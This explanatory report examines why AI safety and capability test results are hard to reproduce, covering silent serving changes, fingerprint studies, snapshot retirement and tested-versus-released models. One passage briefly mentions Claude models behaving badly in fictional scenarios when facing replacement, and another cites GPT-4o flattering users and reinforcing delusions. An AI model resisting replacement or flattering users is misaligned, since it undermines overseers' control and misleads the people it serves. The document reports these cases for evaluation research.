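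Anthropic says that none of this affected the API. The changes reached Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit for building programs on top of Claude. An API test of Opus 4.6 from February would therefore still have been valid for the API in April, but a poor guide to what Claude Code users were getting. Claude Code has its own version numbers, and the fixes for the second and third problems came in versions 2.1.101 and 2.1.116. A tester who had recorded the product version as well as the model name could later have worked out which results were suspect.

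Settings can affect refusals as well as quality. On 13 November 2026, DeepSeek gave customers of `deepseek-flash` an optional safety check, which reviews inputs and outputs and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. Two people who call the same name on the same day can now get different refusal rates if only one has turned the check on.

### Users also become harder to please

Users noticed several of these changes before the provider understood them. But in both Claude episodes, Anthropic had trouble telling the first complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Complaints can also increase when a model has not changed.

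Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured this on Chatbot Arena in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. (Zihan Chen is not the Lingjiao Chen of the GPT-4 study.) Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two models, and then vote for one answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation should not affect the verdict.

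The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models that should have stayed the same, either because they were dated snapshots or because their developers had published the weights. That left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. In the researchers' model of a vote, a visitor sees two answers of quality *q*₁ and *q*₂ and has a threshold *r* for an acceptable answer. The visitor votes "both are bad" when

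max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*.

If such votes become more common for the same pair, either the threshold has risen, visitors are noticing more flaws, or the answers have got worse. Harder prompts or a change in the serving software could make the answers worse even with the same weights.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. At that rate, the share would rise by nearly seven points between a test in March and a repeat in July, even if neither model changed. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when visitors did pick an answer in 2024, the stronger model won about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

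The study relies on providers' promises that their dated snapshots stayed fixed, which a checker may doubt. Secret degradation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's snapshots would also have raised "both are bad" votes. But the rise was larger for pairs of open-weight models (2.12 points a month) than for pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots (1.41). It was also similar across models. When the researchers estimated the monthly trend from pairs that did not include a given model and subtracted it from the votes on that model's own pairs, the average rise across 18 models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Secret degradation would explain this only if many developers had degraded their models at a similar pace.

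Harder prompts are a more plausible alternative. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and for conversation length, lowered the rise only to 1.57 points, and it was still 1.30 points on easy English prompts. But the data contained no prompt text, so these controls relied on labels, which may have missed some ways in which visitors asked for more. The rise also appeared when Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared the same visitors over time, although they identified visitors by network address, which several people can share. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Rising standards are probably the main cause, but the data end in August 2024 and cannot show what raised those standards.

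Complaints are therefore a good reason to run a test, but they are a poor substitute for it. A checker who needs human judges would do better to save March's answers and show them beside July's answers to the same prompts, without telling the judges which are which. A general rise in standards should then affect both sets about equally.

### What the name would have told a checker

The model name would not have revealed any of the changes described here. Checkers had to look elsewhere, and how soon they could find out varied a great deal:

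| Change | Where a checker could find out | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o retraining | OpenAI's explanations | About a week |
| DeepSeek's redirected names | Dated change log | Same day |
| Grok's prompt, February | The prompt itself | While the line was in use |
| Grok's prompt, May and July | xAI's statements | One to four days |
| Claude serving faults | Incident record and postmortem | Up to six weeks |
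| Claude Code's default effort | Dialog box in the product | When the change arrived |
| Claude Code's reasoning bug and length limit | Anthropic's explanation | One to four weeks |

Retraining a model or redirecting its name to another model can alter any safety result, because the weights are different. Changing the system prompt can reverse a result about behaviour without changing the model's capabilities. For example, a test for antisemitic replies on X could have gone well on 6 July 2025 and very badly on 8 July, even though the underlying model was the same.

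Serving faults and lower effort are more likely to lower a model's test scores than to raise them. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, a lower score could make the model seem safer than it is. The routing bug was probably too rare to matter much in most of August 2025. The lower effort default applied to everyone who had not chosen another setting, so it could have had a larger effect on tests run through Claude Code. Anthropic reported no safety results for either episode, so the size of the effect is unknown. Testers can guard against a changed default by setting the effort explicitly, but no setting would have kept their requests from going to the wrong server.

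## Does calling a dated snapshot keep the model fixed?

Pinning a dated snapshot protects against only some of these changes. It protected programs from the GPT-4 switch of June 2023, but it could not keep Claude Sonnet 4 requests from reaching Anthropic's misconfigured servers in August 2025. The amount of protection depends on what the provider promises to keep fixed.

### What providers promise

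OpenAI makes the broadest promise, that customers can lock in a version of GPT-6 Astra "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". This promise doesn't specify which parts of the served configuration OpenAI holds fixed.

When OpenAI moves an alias, it often keeps the old snapshot available. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed `gpt-realtime-mini`, a speech model, to a snapshot dated 15 December 2025. Customers who needed the previous version could call `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`. Someone who had tested the alias before Christmas could still call the same snapshot in late January if they knew when the alias had moved.

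Anthropic makes a narrower and more explicit promise not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model identifier and to release any new version under a new identifier. It also reserves the right to change the router, classifiers and sampling logic, so "configuration" here must cover only part of the serving setup. Anthropic tells customers who notice unexpected differences on a previously stable identifier that the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

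The dateless identifiers that Anthropic introduced with the Claude 4.6 generation are fixed snapshots but easy to mistake for aliases. Abraham and Bucknall, who specialise in this subject, give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, which Anthropic calls a common misconception. Anthropic does move the aliases for older Claude models, typically within a week of releasing a new snapshot, so the release date alone doesn't show which snapshot an alias pointed to during that week.

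On Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, an auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model", according to wording quoted by Abraham and Bucknall. "Stable" describes the kind of release, so the alias still changes when Google releases a newer stable version. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, including Google, offer versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central list showing which version each alias currently points to.

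### What can change around a pinned model

A dated identifier can gain new functions. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI made transparent backgrounds available for `gpt-image-2-2026-04-21`, a dated snapshot of its image model. OpenAI may have changed only the software around the model, but pinning the April snapshot still did not keep the available features fixed.

Routing is harder to observe. Abraham and Bucknall report that none of the nine developers disclosed in its API responses how it routed a request. In October 2025, Anthropic said that snapshots with the same date were identical across all platforms. That may well have been true of the weights, but in August 2025 requests to Sonnet 4 were misrouted far more often on Anthropic's own service than on Amazon's.

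Serving software and hardware can affect a model's output even when the weights are identical. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention backend, the code that computes how each token draws on earlier ones, and the generated text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Scores may have changed less, because differently worded responses can contain the same answer.

Scores can change too, though. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who ran one model on five inference engines, the programs that execute a model, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points, and the success rate of jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points. Some of the variation came from the engines' default settings, which a tester could correct. Swapping engines is probably a bigger change than most routine updates by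 a provider, so these figures show what is possible but are a poor estimate of what usually happens to a hosted snapshot.

### The seed and the fingerprint

OpenAI has offered two tools to customers who want repeatable answers. The first is the seed, a number that sets the starting point of the random number generator used in sampling. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software should pick the same tokens. But a seed does not control the probabilities. If another server computes slightly different ones, the software can pick a different token, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older Chat Completions interface, promises only a "best effort" and states that determinism is not guaranteed.

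The other tool is `system_fingerprint`, a short string returned with an answer. OpenAI says it represents "the backend configuration that the model runs with" and recommends using it with the seed to notice backend changes that might affect determinism. If the same prompt and seed produce different text, a new fingerprint suggests the backend is the reason. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the string also depends on the customer's request settings and that OpenAI has not published exactly what it means.

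OpenAI now marks both fields as deprecated, and its newer Responses API has no fingerprint. Customers who want GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, to use tools must call it through the Responses API. OpenAI also does not let them set the model's temperature or see its log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens). A checker therefore has fewer clues about GPT-6 Astra than about GPT-4o.

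### 69,600 fingerprints

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the fingerprint could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names, 11,600 for each. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests to one name, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. They used the same prompt, account and IP address throughout, so differences in the fingerprint should have come from OpenAI's side.

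| Name called | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the best dated snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints. If the fingerprints for a name have shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, two calls picked at random from the two months match with probability Σ*pᵢ*², which cannot exceed the largest share, given in the last column. Two calls would therefore return different fingerprints at least 92.8% of the time for `gpt-4.1` and at least 81.2% of the time for `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`. A checker who compared one call in March with one in May would nearly always see a different fingerprint, so the difference would be very little evidence that the model had changed.

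The fingerprints were not random, however. `gpt-4o` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` shared 121 fingerprints, 94% of those seen for the snapshot. This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot at the time. `gpt-4.1` and its dated snapshot shared 156, or 96% of the snapshot's. No other pair of names shared any. For these models, a large overlap was apparently good evidence that two names pointed to the same snapshot, though establishing it took thousands of calls. The alias `gpt-4.1` also returned 67 fingerprints that its snapshot never did, for unknown reasons.

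Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no endpoint was stable enough, including dated snapshots. That is right if the fingerprint is supposed to be the identifier. It goes too far as a claim about the models, because they counted fingerprint strings and did not report whether the answers changed when the fingerprints did. They define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations. OpenAI's backend evidently had many variants, but the count cannot show whether any of them would have changed a test result.

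### No detected change at 19 endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked at the outputs instead. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints at ten providers and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. They detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years, or a little over four months each on average.

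At the other nine providers, they flagged 37 suspected changes in 35.9 endpoint-years. At that rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have produced about seven. OpenAI was therefore probably more stable than the others as a group, but zero detections do not mean a rate of zero. If each endpoint had really undergone 0.43 detectable changes a year, 6.9 endpoint-years would still have passed without one about 5% of the time. (This treats the endpoints as independent, which is generous if several names led to the same model.)

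Chauvin and colleagues also set their threshold to exclude small changes. They flagged a change only if the average log probabilities differed by more than 1.0 per token between one set of 24 hourly calls and the next, and if this difference was far above the endpoint's usual variation. A difference of 1.0 means that a token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but those tests did not use this cautious threshold. With it, the method could have missed a light retraining of an OpenAI model, or a larger change rolled out gradually over many days.

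The prompt also limits what the test can detect. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons wouldn't be expected to react to the letter "x", so OpenAI could have made its filters much stricter without affecting the result.

### Why the two results are compatible

Both studies tracked `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, but Chauvin and colleagues followed it from June to December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis began in March 2026. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model in between. The two results therefore cannot contradict each other, but they also cannot establish that fingerprints kept changing while the log probabilities stayed the same.

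Suppose that the backend was just as varied in 2025. There are still two ways for the log probabilities to have looked steady. A new fingerprint may mark a change that has no effect on the probabilities, or an effect smaller than the alarm could detect. Alternatively, different servers may produce noticeably different probabilities, but in a constant mixture. If a share *wₛ* of requests goes to setup *s*, and that setup produces answers with distribution *Pₛ*, a customer's calls come from

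*P* = Σ *wₛPₛ*.

*P* stays the same as long as the shares and the individual distributions do, even though the fingerprint changes from one call to the next. A comparison of daily averages would show no change. A benchmark with many questions would also have the same expected score each time, although individual answers might vary. *P* can change when the shares shift, as they did in August 2025, when a routine change at Anthropic sent more requests to the wrong servers.

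A better experiment would record the fingerprint and the log probabilities on the same calls. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has fields for both, so for models that return both, a checker could see whether a new fingerprint ever coincides with a shift in the probabilities. Neither study reports doing this.

The evidence so far suggests that pinned OpenAI models did not undergo large, sudden changes during the months Chauvin and colleagues monitored them. But they flagged a change on Microsoft Azure's `gpt-4o` endpoint, which had no date in its name, between June and December 2025. They could not tell whether the model or the infrastructure had changed.

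### What to record at each call

A checker can't reconstruct most of this information afterwards, so the test program should save it with every answer:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Identifier sent and `model` field returned | If the reply to an alias names a snapshot, it shows where the alias led |
| Time of the call | The checker can compare it with dated changelogs and incident reports |
| Fingerprint, where available | Large sets of them can be compared, though single ones say little |
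| Host, web address and region | The same model can run on different infrastructure |
| Service tier requested and used | The provider may use a different tier from the one requested |
| System prompt, tools and all settings | Any of them can change the answer |
| Reason for stopping and token counts | They show whether the model ran out of room |

The processing region needs particular care. Since August 2026, OpenAI has let eligible customers choose regional processing for a single request by changing the web address. The reply has no region field, so the checker needs to save the address to have a record of that choice. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models on Amazon's and Google's clouds, Anthropic described a choice between global endpoints, which route requests dynamically, and regional endpoints, which keep requests within a geographic area. Using a regional endpoint at least removes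 one source of variation.

The service tier determines how OpenAI processes a request, and faster tiers cost more. If a customer leaves the tier on "auto", OpenAI takes it from the project's settings. Two laboratories can therefore send identical requests and get different tiers. Setting the tier explicitly and saving the one listed in the reply is safer.

An unrecorded setting, such as the limit on answer length, can badly mislead testers. Verma gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the maximum number of tokens per answer. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59.2% of the answers. If the first tester recorded neither the limit nor why each answer stopped, a second tester who used a different limit could easily mistake the difference in scores for a change in the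 model.

If the developer kept such a record too, the checker who got 54% in July can rule out some explanations for the developer's 62% in March. The two parties tested different versions if the `model` fields list different snapshots, and ran different tests if the token limits differ. Even if everything matches, the systems may still have been different, because the provider's software fills in the `model` field and the fingerprint, and a new safety classifier might not change either. OpenAI's documented reply also contains no signature, so a third party has to trust that the checker copied it accurately.

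The answers are better evidence than the labels because they come from the system under test. The checker should save them in full, with log probabilities where the endpoint returns them, so someone can later compare them with new answers to the same prompts.

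## What happens when the tested snapshot is retired?

A checker can repeat a test only while somebody still serves the model. The provider gives notice that a snapshot will be retired, which is called deprecation, and stops answering requests for it after the retirement date. After that, even a complete log of the March test only identifies the model the developer used and doesn't give a checker access to it.

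### How long snapshots last

The retirement dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the companies' lists of models they have withdrawn or are about to withdraw. The start dates come from the snapshots' names and can be slightly earlier than the release dates. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, shortly after the date in its name.

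| Snapshot | Date in the name | Retirement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0314` | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
| `gpt-4-0613` | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| `o3-2025-04-16` | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| `claude-3-opus-20240229` | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
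| `claude-sonnet-4-20250514` | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

The median of these eight is 21 months, but the older OpenAI models raise it. Anthropic lists eleven retired or retiring snapshots with a date in their names, and their median lifetime is 14 months. Claude 1.0 lasted almost 20 months, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when companies stop supporting software. OpenAI is giving GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 between 16 and 21 months. These figures leave out models with no end date yet, so they probably understate the average lifetime a little.

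Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised versions, while previews may get only two weeks. It makes an exception for safety or compliance problems. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That was three months' notice instead of the promised six, and OpenAI's list of retirements gives no reason.

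A company can remove a model from one product and keep it in another. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but that the API would not change. API customers will have the model for eleven months longer than ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give 26 August 2026 as the date of o3's removal from ChatGPT, fifteen weeks before its API shutdown.

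Cloud companies also set their own retirement dates. Microsoft planned to retire the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 6 June 2025, more than nine months before OpenAI did. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon kept listing Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it. *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from T-Systems, which resells access to many developers' models, gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Anthropic had announced no retirement of Opus 5 by mid-October. A checker who finds a snapshot unavailable should therefore try other hosts, though their filters and serving software may differ.

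Requests for a retired Claude model fail, so the checker at least knows it is gone. Other services substitute a newer model. Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq automatically redirects requests for old model names in Llama, Meta's open-weight family, to newer versions. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. Anyone who reopened one to repeat an experiment would have been using a different model.

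### What can no longer be checked

OpenAI has shut down both GPT-4 snapshots from the 2023 study, so nobody can rerun the prime-number test on them through its ordinary API.

Disputes about the study have also become harder to settle. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* could challenge the original result with new questions only because OpenAI still served the same snapshots. It is still unknown, for example, whether the June version could count happy numbers if a different prompt got it to write out its working. Anyone with an API account could have tested this until 23 October 2026, but now they would need special access from OpenAI.

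Retirement also makes it harder to compare the tested model with later ones, because new models don't always accept the old test settings. Suppose somebody tested Claude Sonnet 4 at temperature zero. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement, but Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error at any temperature setting except the default. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to rerun Sonnet 4 at its default temperature, but Anthropic retired that model in June.

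Testers can reduce this loss by running the old and new models side by side before the old one closes, under conditions that both support. They can then compare later models with the retired one through a chain of such comparisons. If model B beats A by five points, and C later beats B by three on a revised test, C is probably about eight points better than A, assuming the revision did not change the size of the gaps. Each link also adds noise. With 1,000 questions per run and scores near 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 points for one comparison and 3.1 for a chain of two.

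### The withdrawal of Codex

Researchers ran into this problem in March 2023 with Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to write code and had offered as a free limited beta since 2021. On Monday 20 March, OpenAI emailed customers that it would end support for Codex that Thursday. OpenAI explained in the email that its GPT-3.5 models had become good at coding and that closing Codex would let it invest more in its latest models. Users posted the email in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

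Narayanan and Kapoor objected within days on their blog, AI Snake Oil. Their post, *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, counted 96 computer science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) put the number of affected papers at 100 or more, based on a search of a library of language-technology research. Both figures count search results, so they may include papers whose findings did not depend on Codex. The first count would also leave out papers that mention the model only in the main text.

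AI Snake Oil mainly argued that without the exact model, a failed replication cannot show whether the original paper was wrong. OpenAI had recommended GPT-3.5 as a substitute, but AI Snake Oil considered it worse than Codex in some settings. Sometimes GPT-3.5 could not run the same test. One forum user's prompts were more than 5,000 tokens long, which fitted within Codex's limit of about 8,000 but not GPT-3.5 Turbo's limit of 4,096.

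OpenAI partly reversed the shutdown. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will continue to support it for researchers", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers had to apply, and AI Snake Oil complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew who would qualify, how long approval would take or when access would end. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute fault on 2 June 2023, so the main Codex model, `code-davinci-002`, was still running then. OpenAI's list of shutdowns gives two dates for the model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, so the reprieve seems to have lasted about nine months.

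OpenAI had some excuse for the short notice, since Codex was free and had never left beta. AI Snake Oil was also too pessimistic in expecting reproducible research on GPT-4 snapshots to be nearly impossible. OpenAI was then promising to keep them for only three months, but `gpt-4-0314` lasted three years. However, OpenAI's current rules still allow it to withdraw a preview model with two weeks' notice.

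### Why providers retire models

Anthropic retires models mainly because its serving capacity is limited. It explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. A model with few users still needs machines with its weights loaded, and the company would rather use those machines for new releases. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies.

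OpenAI has cited declining usage, better reliability and a simpler choice for developers as reasons for retiring models. These reasons are also largely about cost, since a provider could keep an unpopular model running if doing so were free.

A provider may also retire a model because it behaves unsafely. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one critic's view that GPT-4o was unsafe because it flattered users and reinforced delusions. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but its policy allows faster retirement on safety grounds. This is awkward for a checker, because earlier safety tests most need a second look when the model has been withdrawn as dangerous. Limited access would let approved testers repeat those tests without returning the model to general use.

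Neither company gives theft of the weights as a reason for retirement. Security matters more in deciding who should keep a copy afterwards.

### Keeping the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The commitment also covers models in significant internal use from then on. It may not cover a checkpoint that Anthropic tested but neither released nor used widely.

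Anthropic made the promise partly for reasons unrelated to checking old results. Some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement, and the company also thinks that models might have welfare interests. It interviews each model before retirement and keeps the transcript with the weights, but these interviews can't replace rerunning a benchmark.

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its retired models is valuable because deleting weights is irreversible, while storing them is cheap. However, it doesn't give outsiders the right to use the stored models. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date. It also hasn't arranged for anyone else to take over the weights if the company closes.

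OpenAI's published retirement policy covers notice and migration but does not mention preserving retired models. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user of OpenAI's forum asked the company to publish a policy on what happens to the weights, and to document each major model's behaviour and known limitations before retiring it.

### Who gets access afterwards?

Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept on claude.ai for all paying users and on the API for people who apply. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic promises to grant access liberally. The company chose Opus 3 because users and researchers were unusually attached to it, and has made no such commitment for other models. Continued access to Claude Sonnet 4, which had serving faults in August 2025, would be at least as useful to someone verifying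 which model was tested.

OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity through its sales team so they can keep using a model after its shutdown. A large company could perhaps afford this, but a university group checking a single paper probably couldn't. Most of the expense comes from keeping a model available all the time, so it would be cheaper to load each retired model for a few weeks a year and let approved researchers book time on it.

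Once people have downloaded a model with open weights, its developer cannot withdraw their copies, so they can keep testing it without permission. AI Snake Oil recommended open models such as BLOOM to researchers for this reason. In 2023, Anna Rogers went further and proposed that reviewers should not require comparisons with any model that is not "open and reasonably reproducible", as Willison noted in *3rd April 2023*. That would protect a study of language models in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether GPT-5 or Claude is safe. Developers are unlikely to publish those models' weights just so that others can check old scores. Publishing them would also let anyone remove the safeguards, and it could not be undone.

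A middle course between publishing the weights and leaving them with the developer is for an outside body, such as a national laboratory, to hold a copy and run tests on it under agreed rules. The copy would survive the developer's closure, and the developer would no longer decide alone who may question its results. A weight hash recorded at the time of the original test could show that the deposited files were the ones tested. However, every further copy gives thieves another target, and the holder would need costly hardware and strong security. Deposit seems most worthwhile for the few models whose test results have supported an important decision, such as permission to release a system with dangerous capabilities.

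### Weights without the old software

Stored weights preserve only one part of the served configuration. Suppose Anthropic reloaded Sonnet 4 so that a checker could repeat a test from 31 August 2025. The company has since corrected the routing fault, which was at its worst that day, so the score might well be higher. Without the old routing and sampling software, the checker could not tell whether the first tester had made a mistake or correctly measured the effect of the fault.

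An archive meant for repeating tests would need the serving code, system prompts, safety classifiers, default settings, number format and type of hardware used on the day of the test. Anthropic's commitment doesn't mention any of these.

Testers can also lose the tools they use. When OpenAI retired `codex-mini-latest` in February 2026, it also ended support for a command-running tool that worked only with that model. In August it closed the Assistants API, an interface for building agents. Anyone who had tested GPT-4o through that interface could no longer repeat the test, nearly five months before the model's retirement.

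Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Replicate, does better because it identifies each deployed version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions callable. A hosting company can therefore offer lasting access to fixed versions, although Replicate can do so only for models whose developers let it have the files.

### Saved transcripts

Testers can keep the questions and answers without anyone's permission, and these are often enough to correct a scoring mistake. In the 2023 study, the researchers could remove the formatting marks from the June GPT-4's programs and rescore them without calling the model again. They could also still use the saved replies to check whether the March version was judging whether numbers were prime by their last digit, even though OpenAI has retired that version.

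We cannot tell from transcripts what the model would have done with a different prompt, so the happy-number question remains open. Transcripts may also be incomplete. If the model used tools in a test, a second scorer may not be able to judge whether it succeeded unless the record includes what the tools returned and the state of the files. Developers may also withhold answers about weapons or cyberattacks, in which case an outside body would have to hold those answers under restricted access.

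Testers should keep these records somewhere other than the provider's platform. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI is closing its Evals service, where customers could store and run tests, and its stored prompts will stop working. A laboratory that kept its only copy of a test there could lose it less than two weeks before OpenAI shuts down o3 and GPT-5.

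## Was the model that was tested the model that was released?

Customers can no longer call a snapshot after it is retired, but in some cases they never had access to the tested model because the developer released a different version. The March score of 62% and the July score of 54% could then both be correct, and the gap would have existed on launch day.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples. The December scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* and the April scores from its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025):

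| Version and compute | Score |
|---|---|
| Preview, 172 times the compute of the run below | 87.5% |
| Preview, within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit | 75.7% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% |

Compute here means the amount of calculation a model does while answering. ARC Prize called the 75.7% run "low compute", but that label does not refer to the "low" effort setting on the released model.

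Missing answers cannot explain the whole gap. At medium effort, the released o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still almost 16 points below the cheaper preview run.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model. It could process images, which the preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset (public training puzzles, not the ones ARC Prize used for scoring), but did not train the released model directly on ARC puzzles. Customers also could not get as much compute as the preview had used.

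To separate the model from the compute, let *S*(*m*, *c*) be the score of model *m* with compute *c*. The preview ran with *c*₁ and the released o3 with *c*₂, so the gap is

*S*(preview, *c*₁) − *S*(released, *c*₂) = [*S*(preview, *c*₁) − *S*(released, *c*₁)] + [*S*(released, *c*₁) − *S*(released, *c*₂)].

The left bracket measures the effect of changing the model with compute held constant, and the right bracket measures the effect of changing compute alone. Both contain *S*(released, *c*₁), the released model's score with the preview's compute. Outsiders could not measure that score because OpenAI did not offer that much compute.

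Extra compute could account for a good part of the 22.7 points between the released model at medium effort and the cheaper preview run, because it apparently helps much more at the lower end. Using 172 times as much compute raised the preview's score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. Moving from low to medium effort raised the released model's score by 12 points, though it only about doubled the cost per puzzle (ARC Prize gives these costs for a harder set, ARC-AGI-2). High effort would have been the natural next measurement, but o3 returned only 37 answers at that setting, about 30 of them correct, so its score on all 100 puzzles could have been anything from 30% to 93%.

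The results on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, point more clearly to compute. In December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, claimed that o3 scored over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, published results on 18 April in which the released model scored only about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's.

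If that lower score came from the preview with less compute, compute alone could explain the fall from 25% to 10%. But on ARC-AGI-1, even the cheaper preview run easily beat the released model. The preview's training on ARC puzzles might be the reason, since it would help on ARC-AGI-1 but not on FrontierMath. The cheaper run may also have used a lot of compute. According to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, OpenAI described the released o3 as "tuned for speed", and such tuning could change both the weights and the compute.

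### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a rating of 1417 from LMArena, which runs the Chatbot Arena votes, but the rating was for "an experimental chat version" that differed from the one people could download.

LMArena then tested the released weights, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (2025). AI News reported that several older models beat them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMArena also published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Visitors evidently liked these answers.

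Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the one on the leaderboard was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* says in Meta's defence that the entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and that no rule specifically forbade customised models. Since March 2024, however, the leaderboard's policy had admitted only models that third parties could use through open weights, a public API or a public service (LMSYS, 2024). The experimental version seems to have met none of these conditions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and promised to update its policies.

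Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The researchers argued that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score gets an inflated rating, because the top variant was probably lucky as well as good. Arena (formerly LMArena) replied that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. On the usual rating scale, a model *d* points ahead should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests, so 11 points would raise a 50% win rate to 51.6%.

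Eleven points is probably far too little to explain a drop to 32nd place. The rating misled readers mainly because Meta released a different variant from the one that was rated. More votes would not have corrected this, because visitors would still have been voting on the experimental version. LMArena could resolve the question quickly only because it could run the released weights.

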